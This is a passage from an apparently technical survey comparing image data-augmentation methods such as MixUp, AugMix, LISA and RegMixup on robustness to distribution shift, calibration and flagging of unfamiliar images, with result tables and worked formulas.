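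This comparison holds the architecture and ShakeDrop fixed, so neither can explain the improvement, but it controls for little else. Different groups trained the two networks. The earlier one had an error of about 3.1% on the original test set, while Cubuk and colleagues' own PyramidNet had an error of 2.7% without AutoAugment or Cutout and 2.3% with Cutout alone. About half of the 1.6-point lead on the original images therefore comes from Cutout and differences in training, and some of the lead on the new images probably does too.

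Whether AutoAugment improved relative robustness depends on how it is measured. The gap between the two test sets shrank from 4.6 to 2.9 points with AutoAugment, but the error grew by a factor of 2.9 from one set to the other, compared with 2.5 without it. Networks may also lose fewer points on this test set simply because they are more accurate, which only a measure of effective robustness would take into account.

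*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a better-controlled test of MixUp, training the same networks with and without it and averaging five runs. On the original CIFAR-10 images, MixUp lowered the error of both WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50 by 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10.1, it lowered error by 0.6 points for WideResNet-28-10 and 1.5 for ResNet-50, and on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected set, by 1.8 and 1.3 points respectively. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.55 points on the original test images but only 0.05 on ImageNetV2. In these results, MixUp did not consistently help more on the new test sets than on the original ones.

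### Renditions, storefronts and clothes

*The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, introduced test sets with larger and more specific differences. The first, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, embroidery and cartoons. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so networks trained on it have seen few such images. The table compares error rates on these renditions with error rates on photographs from the same 200 classes. All rows except the last are for ResNet-50.

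| Training | Photographs | Renditions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
| Pretraining on ten times more labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
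| Ordinary, ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

DeepAugment takes a network designed to reproduce or sharpen images and randomly changes some of its weights and internal signals, for example by zeroing or negating them. It then passes each training photograph through the altered network, which produces a distorted but recognizable version. The classifier trains on both this version and the original.

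DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on photographs, so they clearly improved relative robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to the way the augmentations distort texture. Ordinary networks rely on natural textures such as fur, which a cartoon or embroidered dog lacks.

Taori and colleagues had concluded from ImageNetV2 that augmentation did not significantly improve robustness to natural shifts. The two findings are compatible, because ImageNetV2's photographs have much the same textures as ImageNet's. A natural shift can also resemble a synthetic one. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C's simulated corruptions also helped on 1,000 photographs with real blur.

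The ImageNet-R experiments did not include MixUp, but Pinto and colleagues tested it on the same images. MixUp raised ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions from 36.4% to 39.1%, and on a separate set of sketches from 24.7% to 26.3%. Both gains are larger than the half-point gain on the original test images, so it seems to help somewhat with changes of style. In the same experiments AugMix gained only 1.9 points on renditions, compared with 5.0 in the table above, so the size of the gains depends on the training setup.

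The second dataset consists of Google Street View images of storefronts, which the network sorts into 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images show storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. Each test set changes one condition, such as the year or the country, and keeps the others the same.

| Training | Same conditions | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
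| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

Changing the year made almost no difference, but moving to France roughly doubled the error for every method. AugMix reduced the French error by 1.3 points, about twice its reduction under the original conditions. DeepAugment, the best single method on renditions, increased the French error by 2.4 points. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, and distorting textures does not reproduce those differences.

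The third dataset tests how well models handle changes in how people photograph clothes. The 48,000 training images show clothes at medium size, partly hidden and without zoom. Each image can contain several garments, so the scores are mean average precision (mAP), where higher is better.

| Training | Same conditions | Hardly hidden | Heavily hidden | Medium zoom | Large zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
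| Ordinary | 77.6 | 51.5 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 73.3 |
| Random Erasing | 78.9 | 52.5 | 42.6 | 48.8 | 73.4 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 54.6 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 72.5 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 55.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 73.1 |

Scores were 26 points lower on clothes in almost full view than on partly hidden ones. Occlusion can't explain that gap, so the test sets must differ in other ways too, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

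The Random Erasing result matters because it comes from real occlusion, whereas most occlusion tests use rectangles. Random Erasing raised the score by 1.4 points on heavily hidden clothes, but also by 1.3 points under the original conditions. AugMix and style transfer, which erase nothing, did slightly better on the hidden clothes. Training with blank rectangles therefore brought no visible advantage specific to occlusion. However, the training photographs already showed partly hidden clothes, which may have reduced the benefit of Random Erasing.

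Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tested consistently improved robustness. Their datasets change different things (texture, building architecture, framing), and an augmentation that varies one of them does not expose a network to changes in the others.

### MixUp against well-tuned ordinary training

Many methods are meant to help networks cope with new domains, but researchers had tested them on different networks and tuned them in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) therefore built a common test called DomainBed, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. DomainBed has seven datasets, each with several domains. Within each dataset, a network trains on all the domains but one and is tested on the one left out. This is repeated for every domain.

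DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings for each method and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Their version of MixUp blends images from different domains. The table shows accuracy on the unseen domain with standard errors. It omits two datasets of handwritten digits on which the methods differed by at most 0.1 points.

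| Dataset | What differs between domains | Ordinary | MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 77.4 ± 0.3% | 77.7 ± 0.4% |
| PACS | style, such as photo or cartoon | 85.7 ± 0.5% | 84.3 ± 0.5% |
| Office-Home | style, such as photo or clip art | 67.5 ± 0.5% | 69.0 ± 0.1% |
| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 ± 0.4% | 48.9 ± 0.8% |
| DomainNet | style, such as photo or sketch | 41.2 ± 0.2% | 39.6 ± 0.1% |

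Over all seven datasets, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and MixUp 67.1%, but some differences on individual datasets look real. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the comparison with two other rules for choosing settings, one of which used images from the test domain. Under all three rules, MixUp was about 1 to 1.5 points better on Office-Home and about 1.5 points worse on DomainNet. Its advantage on Terra Incognita almost disappeared under the other two rules, and on PACS the order of the methods changed with the rule. Office-Home and DomainNet both involve changes of style, so the type of shift does not reliably predict whether MixUp will help.

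For these five datasets, "ordinary" training meant fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared this baseline with the best published average on four datasets, and it did better on all four. The experiment therefore shows that MixUp adds little to a strong recipe that already includes augmentation, not that augmentation is useless for new domains.

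Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, compared random mixing (MixUp or CutMix, depending on the dataset) with ordinary training on three image datasets from *WILDS*. As in DomainBed, mixing helped on one dataset and hurt on another. On satellite images from new years, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.8% to 34.2%, with each figure varying by about half a point between runs. On microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, accuracy fell from 29.9% to 26.5%, with similar variation. On tissue images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.2%, but results varied by 5 or 6 points between runs, so the difference is too small to be meaningful.

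### When an augmentation matches the shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, offer a way to think about these inconsistent results. They describe each image by attributes, such as an object's shape and colour, one of which is the label. The joint distribution of the attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$ and the image $x$ is then

$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\; p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

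They assume that a shift changes how often each combination of attributes occurs (the first factor) but not what an image with given attributes looks like (the second factor). For example, a red heart looks the same in training and testing, but red hearts may be common in one and rare in the other.

An augmentation helps if it produces images like those from the combinations of factors missing from the training set. If all the training hearts are red and the test hearts are blue, changing the colours helps, but rotating the hearts doesn't.

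Wiles and colleagues tested 19 methods on six datasets under three kinds of shift: two attributes were correlated in training but not in testing, some attribute values were rare in training, or some were missing from it. They trained more than 85,000 models, with five random seeds per setting. No method was best across all datasets and shifts. Domain-generalization methods, in which they included MixUp across domains, rarely did much better than hand-designed augmentation. Crops and colour changes generally helped, while results for AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix varied more between datasets.

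The effects of single operations were consistent with the framework. Colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured objects, whose test objects had colours missing from training, but they reduced accuracy on stained tissue images. Inverting colours helped on two datasets and hurt on three others, including one of wildlife photographs.

A learned augmentation was the best method under spurious correlation, where a misleading attribute is correlated with the label in the training data. It trains a second network to change one attribute of an image, such as turning a red heart blue. The method works only as well as this second network does, and it requires attribute labels for the training images.

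### LISA: choosing which images to mix

Yao and colleagues also use domain labels to break misleading correlations, but without an image-generating network. Their method, LISA (Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation), changes only how MixUp or CutMix picks a partner for each image:

- With probability $p_{\mathrm{sel}}$, the partner has the same label but comes from a different domain.
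- Otherwise, the partner comes from the same domain but has a different label.

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this problem, shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and most of the training birds appear on the matching background. A network can therefore do well in training by using the background alone. Ordinary MixUp does little to prevent this, because it often blends images such as a gull at sea and a sparrow in a wood, which mixes the backgrounds in the same proportion as the labels.

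LISA's first rule blends an image of a gull at sea with one of a gull in a field. The label stays entirely "waterbird" even though the background is mixed, so the background becomes a poor clue to the label. The second rule blends a gull at sea with a sparrow at sea. The label changes while the background is still sea, so only the birds can account for the change in label.

A simple linear model shows what happens to the averages. Let an image's features be

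$$x = m + y\,\Delta + d\,b + \text{noise},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and $d$ is 1 for water and 0 for land. $\Delta$ is the effect of the bird and $b$ that of the background. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that each mismatched combination makes up a share $a$ of the training images. A share $1-2a$ of the waterbirds and $2a$ of the landbirds are then on water, so the class averages differ by

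$$\Delta + (1-4a)\,b.$$

If $a$ is 5%, the second term is $0.8b$, and a classifier fitted to these data will rely partly on the background. Under LISA's first rule, every blend contains one water and one land background. Because $\lambda$ averages 1/2, the average background is half water in both classes, so $b$ cancels and only $\Delta$ remains.

Yao and colleagues proved a related result for data with a Gaussian distribution in each group. If the misleading correlation is strong enough and the sample is large, LISA has a lower error on the worst group than ordinary training (ERM) or MixUp. MixUp's failure to solve the problem is consistent with Hanselle and colleagues' finding that it selects the same linear least-squares model as ERM.

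The experiments measured accuracy on the combination of class and domain where it was lowest. The table below also includes two other remedies, upweighting, which gives rare groups more weight in training, and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| MixUp | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% |
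| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| MixUp and upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| GroupDRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The digits are red or green, and their colour matches the label in 80% of the training images. In the face images, hair colour is correlated with gender. MixUp alone did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, so developers worried about rare groups have little reason to expect it to help.

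Most of LISA's gain probably comes from rebalancing. With two domains, every same-label blend contains one image from each, so rare combinations appear far more often than in the original data. Upweighting achieves much of the same improvement without mixing. LISA's lead of 1.3 to 3.6 points over MixUp with upweighting is a better estimate of what its choice of partners adds. Overall accuracy on Waterbirds was lower with LISA, at 91.8% compared with 97.0% for ordinary training.

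For new domains, Yao and colleagues blended only images with the same label. On the three *WILDS* image datasets, they also ignored which domain the images came from, because labels and domains were only weakly related. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by about 3 points to 35.5% in the worst satellite region and by 2 points to 31.9% on new batches of cell images. The best way to pair images depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues had found that same-class blending did not reproduce MixUp's gains on ordinary test images, and Yao and colleagues found that random mixing beat LISA on data without misleading correlations.

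LISA's advantage over ordinary training grew with the size of the shift. On MetaShift, a set of photographs with two classes, its lead rose from 1.2 points when the training backgrounds were closest to those in the test to 4.3 points when they were furthest away. LISA was 37.5% accurate at that largest distance.

### RegMixup: keeping the original images

Ordinary MixUp almost never trains a network on an unblended image, which limits how strong the blends can usefully be. Pinto and colleagues' solution, RegMixup, is to train on each original image as well as on a blend:

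$$\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \eta\, \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the MixUp loss, with the weight $\eta$ normally set to 1. Because the first term keeps the network accurate on real images, the second can use much stronger blends. The best values of $\alpha$ were 10 and 20. At $\alpha = 10$, each image makes up between 29% and 71% of the blend about 95% of the time.

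The table shows accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR sets and for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet sets. ImageNet-A contains photographs that researchers chose because an ordinary network misclassified them.

| Test images | Ordinary | MixUp | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.14% | 97.01% | 97.46% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.73% | 91.29% | 92.79% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 84.79% | 86.55% | 88.05% |
| ImageNet | 76.60% | 77.15% | 77.68% |
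| ImageNetV2 | 64.53% | 64.58% | 65.66% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 36.41% | 39.05% | 39.76% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.72% | 26.34% | 26.98% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.76% | 3.29% | 5.96% |

RegMixup did best on every test set. On ImageNetV2 its gain over ordinary training was 1.1 points, the same as on the original ImageNet images, so it improved absolute but not relative robustness there. Its gains on both re-collected CIFAR-10 sets and on renditions were clearly larger than on the original images.

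AugMix beat RegMixup by about 7 points on the simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10-C but trailed it by 1.2 and 2.2 points on the two re-collected CIFAR-10 sets. It also trailed on every ImageNet set in the table. A developer who chose between them by their scores on simulated corruptions would have picked the worse method for these natural shifts.

RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network, compared with 1.2 times for MixUp. It processes two versions of each image per update, while the ordinary and MixUp networks process one, so part of its advantage may come from extra exposure to the data. Fong and Vedaldi controlled for such exposure in their erasing experiments. Pinto and colleagues tuned all the methods on a tenth of the test set, which they left out of the final test. This tuning used some information about the original test distribution, but it should not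 favour RegMixup in particular.

### Augmentation or more pretraining data

A developer can start from a network pretrained on a large dataset instead of altering a small one. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on about 14 million labelled images, ten times as many as the usual ImageNet set contains. This lowered its error on renditions by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.0 for AugMix and 10.7 for AugMix with DeepAugment. The extra photographs apparently did little to prepare the network for renditions such as cartoons and embroidery. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images, which include renditions, could help.

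On the clothing photographs the order reversed, and pretraining helped more than AugMix. It raised the average score over eight shifts from 55.1 to 58.3, compared with 57.3 for AugMix. Pretraining also scored highest under the original conditions, so it mostly produced a better classifier overall.

Wiles and colleagues found pretraining to be among the most dependable methods, especially when some attribute values were rare in training. When they shrank the training set, pretraining still worked well, but hand-designed augmentations performed poorly. However, pretraining often failed to help on tissue images and wildlife photographs, the two real-world datasets in their study. Its strong results on the other datasets may be partly due to image size, because the researchers enlarged the images to 224 pixels for the pretrained network, while three of those datasets otherwise used 64-pixel images.

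Pretraining and augmentation can be combined, and DomainBed provides the most direct evidence on whether MixUp still helps a pretrained network. On the five datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, average accuracy was 63.8% with their ordinary recipe and 63.9% with MixUp added. The ordinary recipe already included crops and colour changes, and they considered such augmentation especially important when it imitates the differences between domains.

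These comparisons date from 2020 to 2022, and ResNet-50 is small compared with current vision models. A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied images has probably already seen many styles and places, so MixUp or AutoAugment would help it less. Augmentation might still matter for images that are rare in general collections, such as cells under a microscope. But random mixing lowered accuracy on such images in Yao and colleagues' experiments, so a developer would have to test each augmentation on images from a domain left out of training.

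## Confidence estimates under shift

Even a network that is accurate on unfamiliar images makes some mistakes, and they do less harm if they are caught. A car can slow down when its camera system's prediction of whether a shape in the fog is a person is uncertain, and a hospital can send a scan to a radiologist when the network's prediction is uncertain. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Mixup Training* that these safeguards work only if the network's output indicates when its prediction is likely to be wrong.

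The usual indicator of whether a prediction is right is confidence, the probability that the network gives to its top class. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. Distribution shift can break this match. For example, fog may lower accuracy but leave confidence high, in which case a self-driving car that slows down only when confidence is low would keep its speed.

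### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort test images into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

| Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 55% | 5 points too low |
| 300 | 75% | 65% | 10 points too high |
| 500 | 95% | 75% | 20 points too high |

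If this system acts without human review whenever its confidence is above 90%, its designers will expect about 25 errors among the last 500 images, but it will make 125.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images $n_m$ in each bin $m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big| = 0.2 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 14 \text{ points}.$$

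Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big)^2} = \sqrt{0.2 \times 25 + 0.3 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 400} \approx 15.3 \text{ points}.$$

Neither measure separates overconfidence from underconfidence, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous. Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore added an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each gap by the bin's confidence. In the example, this error is $0.3 \times 0.75 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.95 \times 20 \approx 11.8$ points.

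### MixUp on clean and corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues measured RMS calibration error as well as accuracy in their AugMix experiments. The table shows results for two of their four networks and the average over all four, in percent.

| Training | DenseNet, clean | DenseNet, corrupted | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, corrupted | Average, clean | Average, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
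| Ordinary | 7.5 | 26.7 | 6.8 | 27.6 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 6.4 | 27.8 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| CutMix | 5.4 | 25.6 | 5.0 | 17.8 | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment, without overlapping operations | 6.0 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 17.1 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| MixUp | 15.6 | 12.9 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| AugMix | 5.0 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

MixUp roughly doubled the calibration error of two networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and more than halved it on corrupted ones. It also worsened calibration on clean images and improved it on corrupted images for the other two networks. A developer who checked calibration only on clean images would reject MixUp, even though it makes a network's confidence match its accuracy much more closely in noise or fog than ordinary training does.

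AutoAugment reduced calibration error on corrupted images for all four networks, by 5.6 points on average. Cutout had inconsistent effects across the four, reducing the error by 8 points for WideResNet but raising it by 5 for ResNeXt. On clean images, the differences between Cutout, CutMix and AutoAugment are too small to matter, because each bin held only 100 predictions and even a perfectly calibrated network with 95% accuracy could have a measured calibration error of about 2% by chance.

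### Too much confidence or too little

MixUp's reversal probably occurs because its soft labels train a network to be less confident. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) describes the blending weight $\lambda$ as a gauge for the network's confidence, because training pulls the predicted probabilities toward $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The lower confidence understates the network's accuracy on clean images, where it is nearly always right, but is much closer to its accuracy on corrupted ones.

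This explanation requires MixUp networks to be underconfident on clean images, and the AugMix table gives only the size of the errors. Thulasidasan and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 help to settle the direction:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| MixUp, $\alpha$ = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
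| MixUp, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

The weaker setting was $\alpha = 0.4$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the high ECE at $\alpha = 1$ to underconfidence, and arithmetic confirms this for CIFAR-10. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a network that is wrong on 4% of images can have at most 4 points of overconfidence in its ECE. At least 6 of the 10 points must be underconfidence. They found that overconfidence error fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased, while ECE was lowest for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4 and then rose.

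If Hendrycks and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, as Zhang and colleagues did on CIFAR, their MixUp networks were probably underconfident on clean images too. The results on corrupted images fit this, since MixUp's average calibration error fell from 13.9% to 11.4% even though its accuracy fell by 18 points. An overconfident network would normally become worse calibrated as its accuracy fell, whereas an underconfident network's accuracy falls toward its confidence. The 11.4% is an average over weak and strong corruptions, so it may combine underconfidence in light fog with overconfidence in thick fog.

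Soft labels alone may not explain MixUp's results, because CutMix also uses them, yet it was well calibrated on clean images and improved calibration only modestly on corrupted ones. Perhaps the sharp border around a pasted patch lets the network detect composite images and lower its confidence only on those, whereas a faint MixUp blend can look almost like an ordinary photograph. Weight decay may also contribute to the difference, since it affects calibration and Hendrycks and colleagues used a lower value for MixUp than for the other methods.

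AugMix had the lowest average error on both kinds of image without softening any labels. Its accuracy fell much less under corruption, so its confidence didn't have to fall as far to match.

### Why studies of MixUp disagree

Thulasidasan and colleagues found that MixUp makes networks significantly better calibrated on several image datasets, including ImageNet, and on text. The improvement lasted through 1,000 epochs of training. It disappeared when they blended only the images and kept the label of the image with the larger weight, so the benefit came from the soft labels. However, *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reported cases in which MixUp made calibration worse.

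Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, traced this contradiction to the choice of $\alpha$. They also argued that a fair comparison should include temperature scaling, a cheap correction that developers can apply after training. A network computes a score $z_k$ for each class before turning the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$:

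$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If a model gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67% at a temperature of $T = 1$, 51% at $T = 2$ and 87% at $T = 0.5$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the value of $T$ that gives the best calibration on a validation set.

The table shows ECE in percent for Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes and smaller images.

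| Dataset | Ordinary, before scaling | MixUp, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | MixUp, $\alpha$ = 1 | Ordinary, after scaling | MixUp, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | MixUp, $\alpha$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.67 | 1.89 | 13.7 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.99 | 2.22 | 11.5 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5 | 6.63 | 7.44 | 2.41 | 1.87 | 2.66 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5 | 7.51 | 7.44 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.65 |

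Before scaling, strong MixUp hurts calibration on the two easier datasets, where the ordinary network is fairly well calibrated, and helps on the two harder ones, where it is very overconfident. Like a harder dataset, corruption apparently makes the ordinary network overconfident, so MixUp's lower confidence becomes an advantage.

After temperature scaling, most of MixUp's calibration benefit disappears. Across four datasets, four networks and three values of $\alpha$, MixUp had a lower ECE than ordinary training in 29 of 48 comparisons before scaling, but in only 7 after it. At $\alpha = 1$, MixUp raised the scaled ECE by an average of only 0.1 to 0.5 points, depending on the dataset, while scaling lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's ECE on Tiny-ImageNet by 19 points. Temperature scaling therefore affects calibration far more than MixUp does, at least when the test images resemble the validation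 images.

A temperature chosen on clean images may not improve calibration under shift. It would raise the confidence of an underconfident MixUp network, which would tend to make its calibration worse in fog, and lower the confidence of an overconfident ordinary network, which would tend to make its calibration better. Scaling would therefore probably narrow MixUp's lead in the AugMix table, where the confidence values may be unscaled. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) likewise warns that temperature scaling can change how methods rank in a calibration comparison.

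### Separating the labels from the blending

Wang and colleagues tested parts of MixUp separately to find out why MixUp networks respond less well to scaling. They used Carratino and colleagues' result that MixUp amounts to shrinking the data toward its average and then adding noise. The table shows the change from ordinary training in percentage points, averaged over four ResNets, with ECE measured after scaling.

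| Training | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp, $\alpha$ = 1 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.10 | +3.55 |
| Shrinking without noise | +0.91 | −1.01 | +2.24 | −3.92 |
| Only labels mixed | +0.78 | −0.21 | +1.56 | +1.50 |
| Only images mixed | −0.21 | +0.64 | −0.53 | +0.18 |
| Only images of the same class mixed | −0.11 | +0.08 | −0.69 | −1.12 |
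| Blends separated before the loss | −0.04 | +1.41 | −0.53 | +3.38 |

The two variants that only soften labels or shrink the data had the worst calibration after temperature scaling, while those with one-hot labels did better than ordinary training. This is compatible with Thulasidasan and colleagues' finding that soft labels were essential. Soft labels reduce overconfidence during training, but they may also make the network's confidence on easy and hard images more alike. A single temperature raises or lowers all the confidence values together, so it can't restore a distinction the network never learned.

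The last row is Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy. It blends the same two images twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and assumes that the network's scores blend in the same proportions. The score for the first image alone is then

$$\hat{z}_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\, f(\tilde{x}_1) - (1-\lambda_1)\, f(\tilde{x}_2)}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the blends get dog scores of 4.2 and 1.8, the recovered score is $(0.8 \times 4.2 - 0.2 \times 1.8)/0.6 = 5$. The network trains on the recovered scores with the original one-hot labels. Training this way kept nearly all of MixUp's accuracy gain on both datasets without raising the scaled ECE.

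### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which often improves both accuracy and calibration. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that adding augmentation with soft labels to an ensemble improved accuracy further but made calibration worse, because the two methods compound each other's underconfidence.

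The arithmetic of averaging explains part of this. If three networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the third prefers "cat" at 0.6, their average confidence is 0.77 but the ensemble's is only 0.70. An ensemble cannot be more confident than its members are on average, though it is usually more accurate. Averaging therefore improves calibration when the members are overconfident and worsens it when MixUp has already made them underconfident. Wen and colleagues proposed a correction that kept the accuracy gain and restored good calibration.

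*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports the opposite result, with better calibration and accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. Its method trains each network in the ensemble with a different augmentation and mixes in some unaltered images. The two findings probably don't conflict, because this method appears to build on AugMix, which does not soften labels.

### Transformers and image-question models

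Most of the networks above are convolutional. In their MergeMix experiments, Jin and colleagues measured ECE for vision transformers on ordinary test images:

| Network | Dataset | Epochs | MixUp | CutMix | MergeMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 8.6% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | CIFAR-100 | 600 | 6.4% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| ViT-Small | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.7% |
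| ViT-Small | CIFAR-100 | 600 | 9.0% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| ViT-Large | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 4.8% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| DeiT-Small | ImageNet | 300 | 5.7% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

CutMix's large advantage over MixUp on clean CIFAR-10 images does not appear with these networks. MixUp did better after 200 epochs and CutMix after 600, so which one looks better calibrated can depend on the length of training. MergeMix was best on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without mixing, so we can't tell from it whether any of these methods improves on ordinary training.

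Jin and colleagues did include such a baseline for LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. Here they used the mixed images differently, training the model to give the correct answer a higher probability for the intact image than for the mixed one. Mixing did not reliably improve calibration in this model. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, ECE was 8.5% with fine-tuning alone, 6.1% with MixUp and 6.7% with CutMix. On two other question sets, neither method changed ECE by more than 0.6 points. On a fourth, made up of science questions, MixUp made almost no difference and CutMix raised ECE from 21.7% to 24.7%.

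### Flagging unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object can't correctly label an eleventh. Ideally it would give such an image low confidence, so that the system could flag it. This requires unfamiliar images to get lower confidence than familiar ones, which good calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee.

The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on STL-10 and tested it with ImageNet photographs of classes absent from its training data and with images of pure Gaussian noise:

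| Method | Unfamiliar classes | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| MixUp, $\alpha$ = 0.4 | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Dropout at test time | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |

MixUp made both noise and real photographs easier to flag, but the gain on photographs was only 2.7 points, and about one pair in six was still ranked in the wrong order. The much larger gain on noise would help with a broken camera but is little evidence that MixUp would help with an unexpected animal on the road. These results come from a single network trained on one dataset, so the smaller gain in particular needs confirmation. The test did not include CutMix, and CutMix's calibration on familiar images is a poor guide to how it would do.

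Temperature scaling performed surprisingly badly. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute this to scaling lowering confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images. But a moderate temperature usually changes the order of images by confidence only slightly, so the fall from 81% to 56% may reflect something specific to this experiment.

### Handing over uncertain cases

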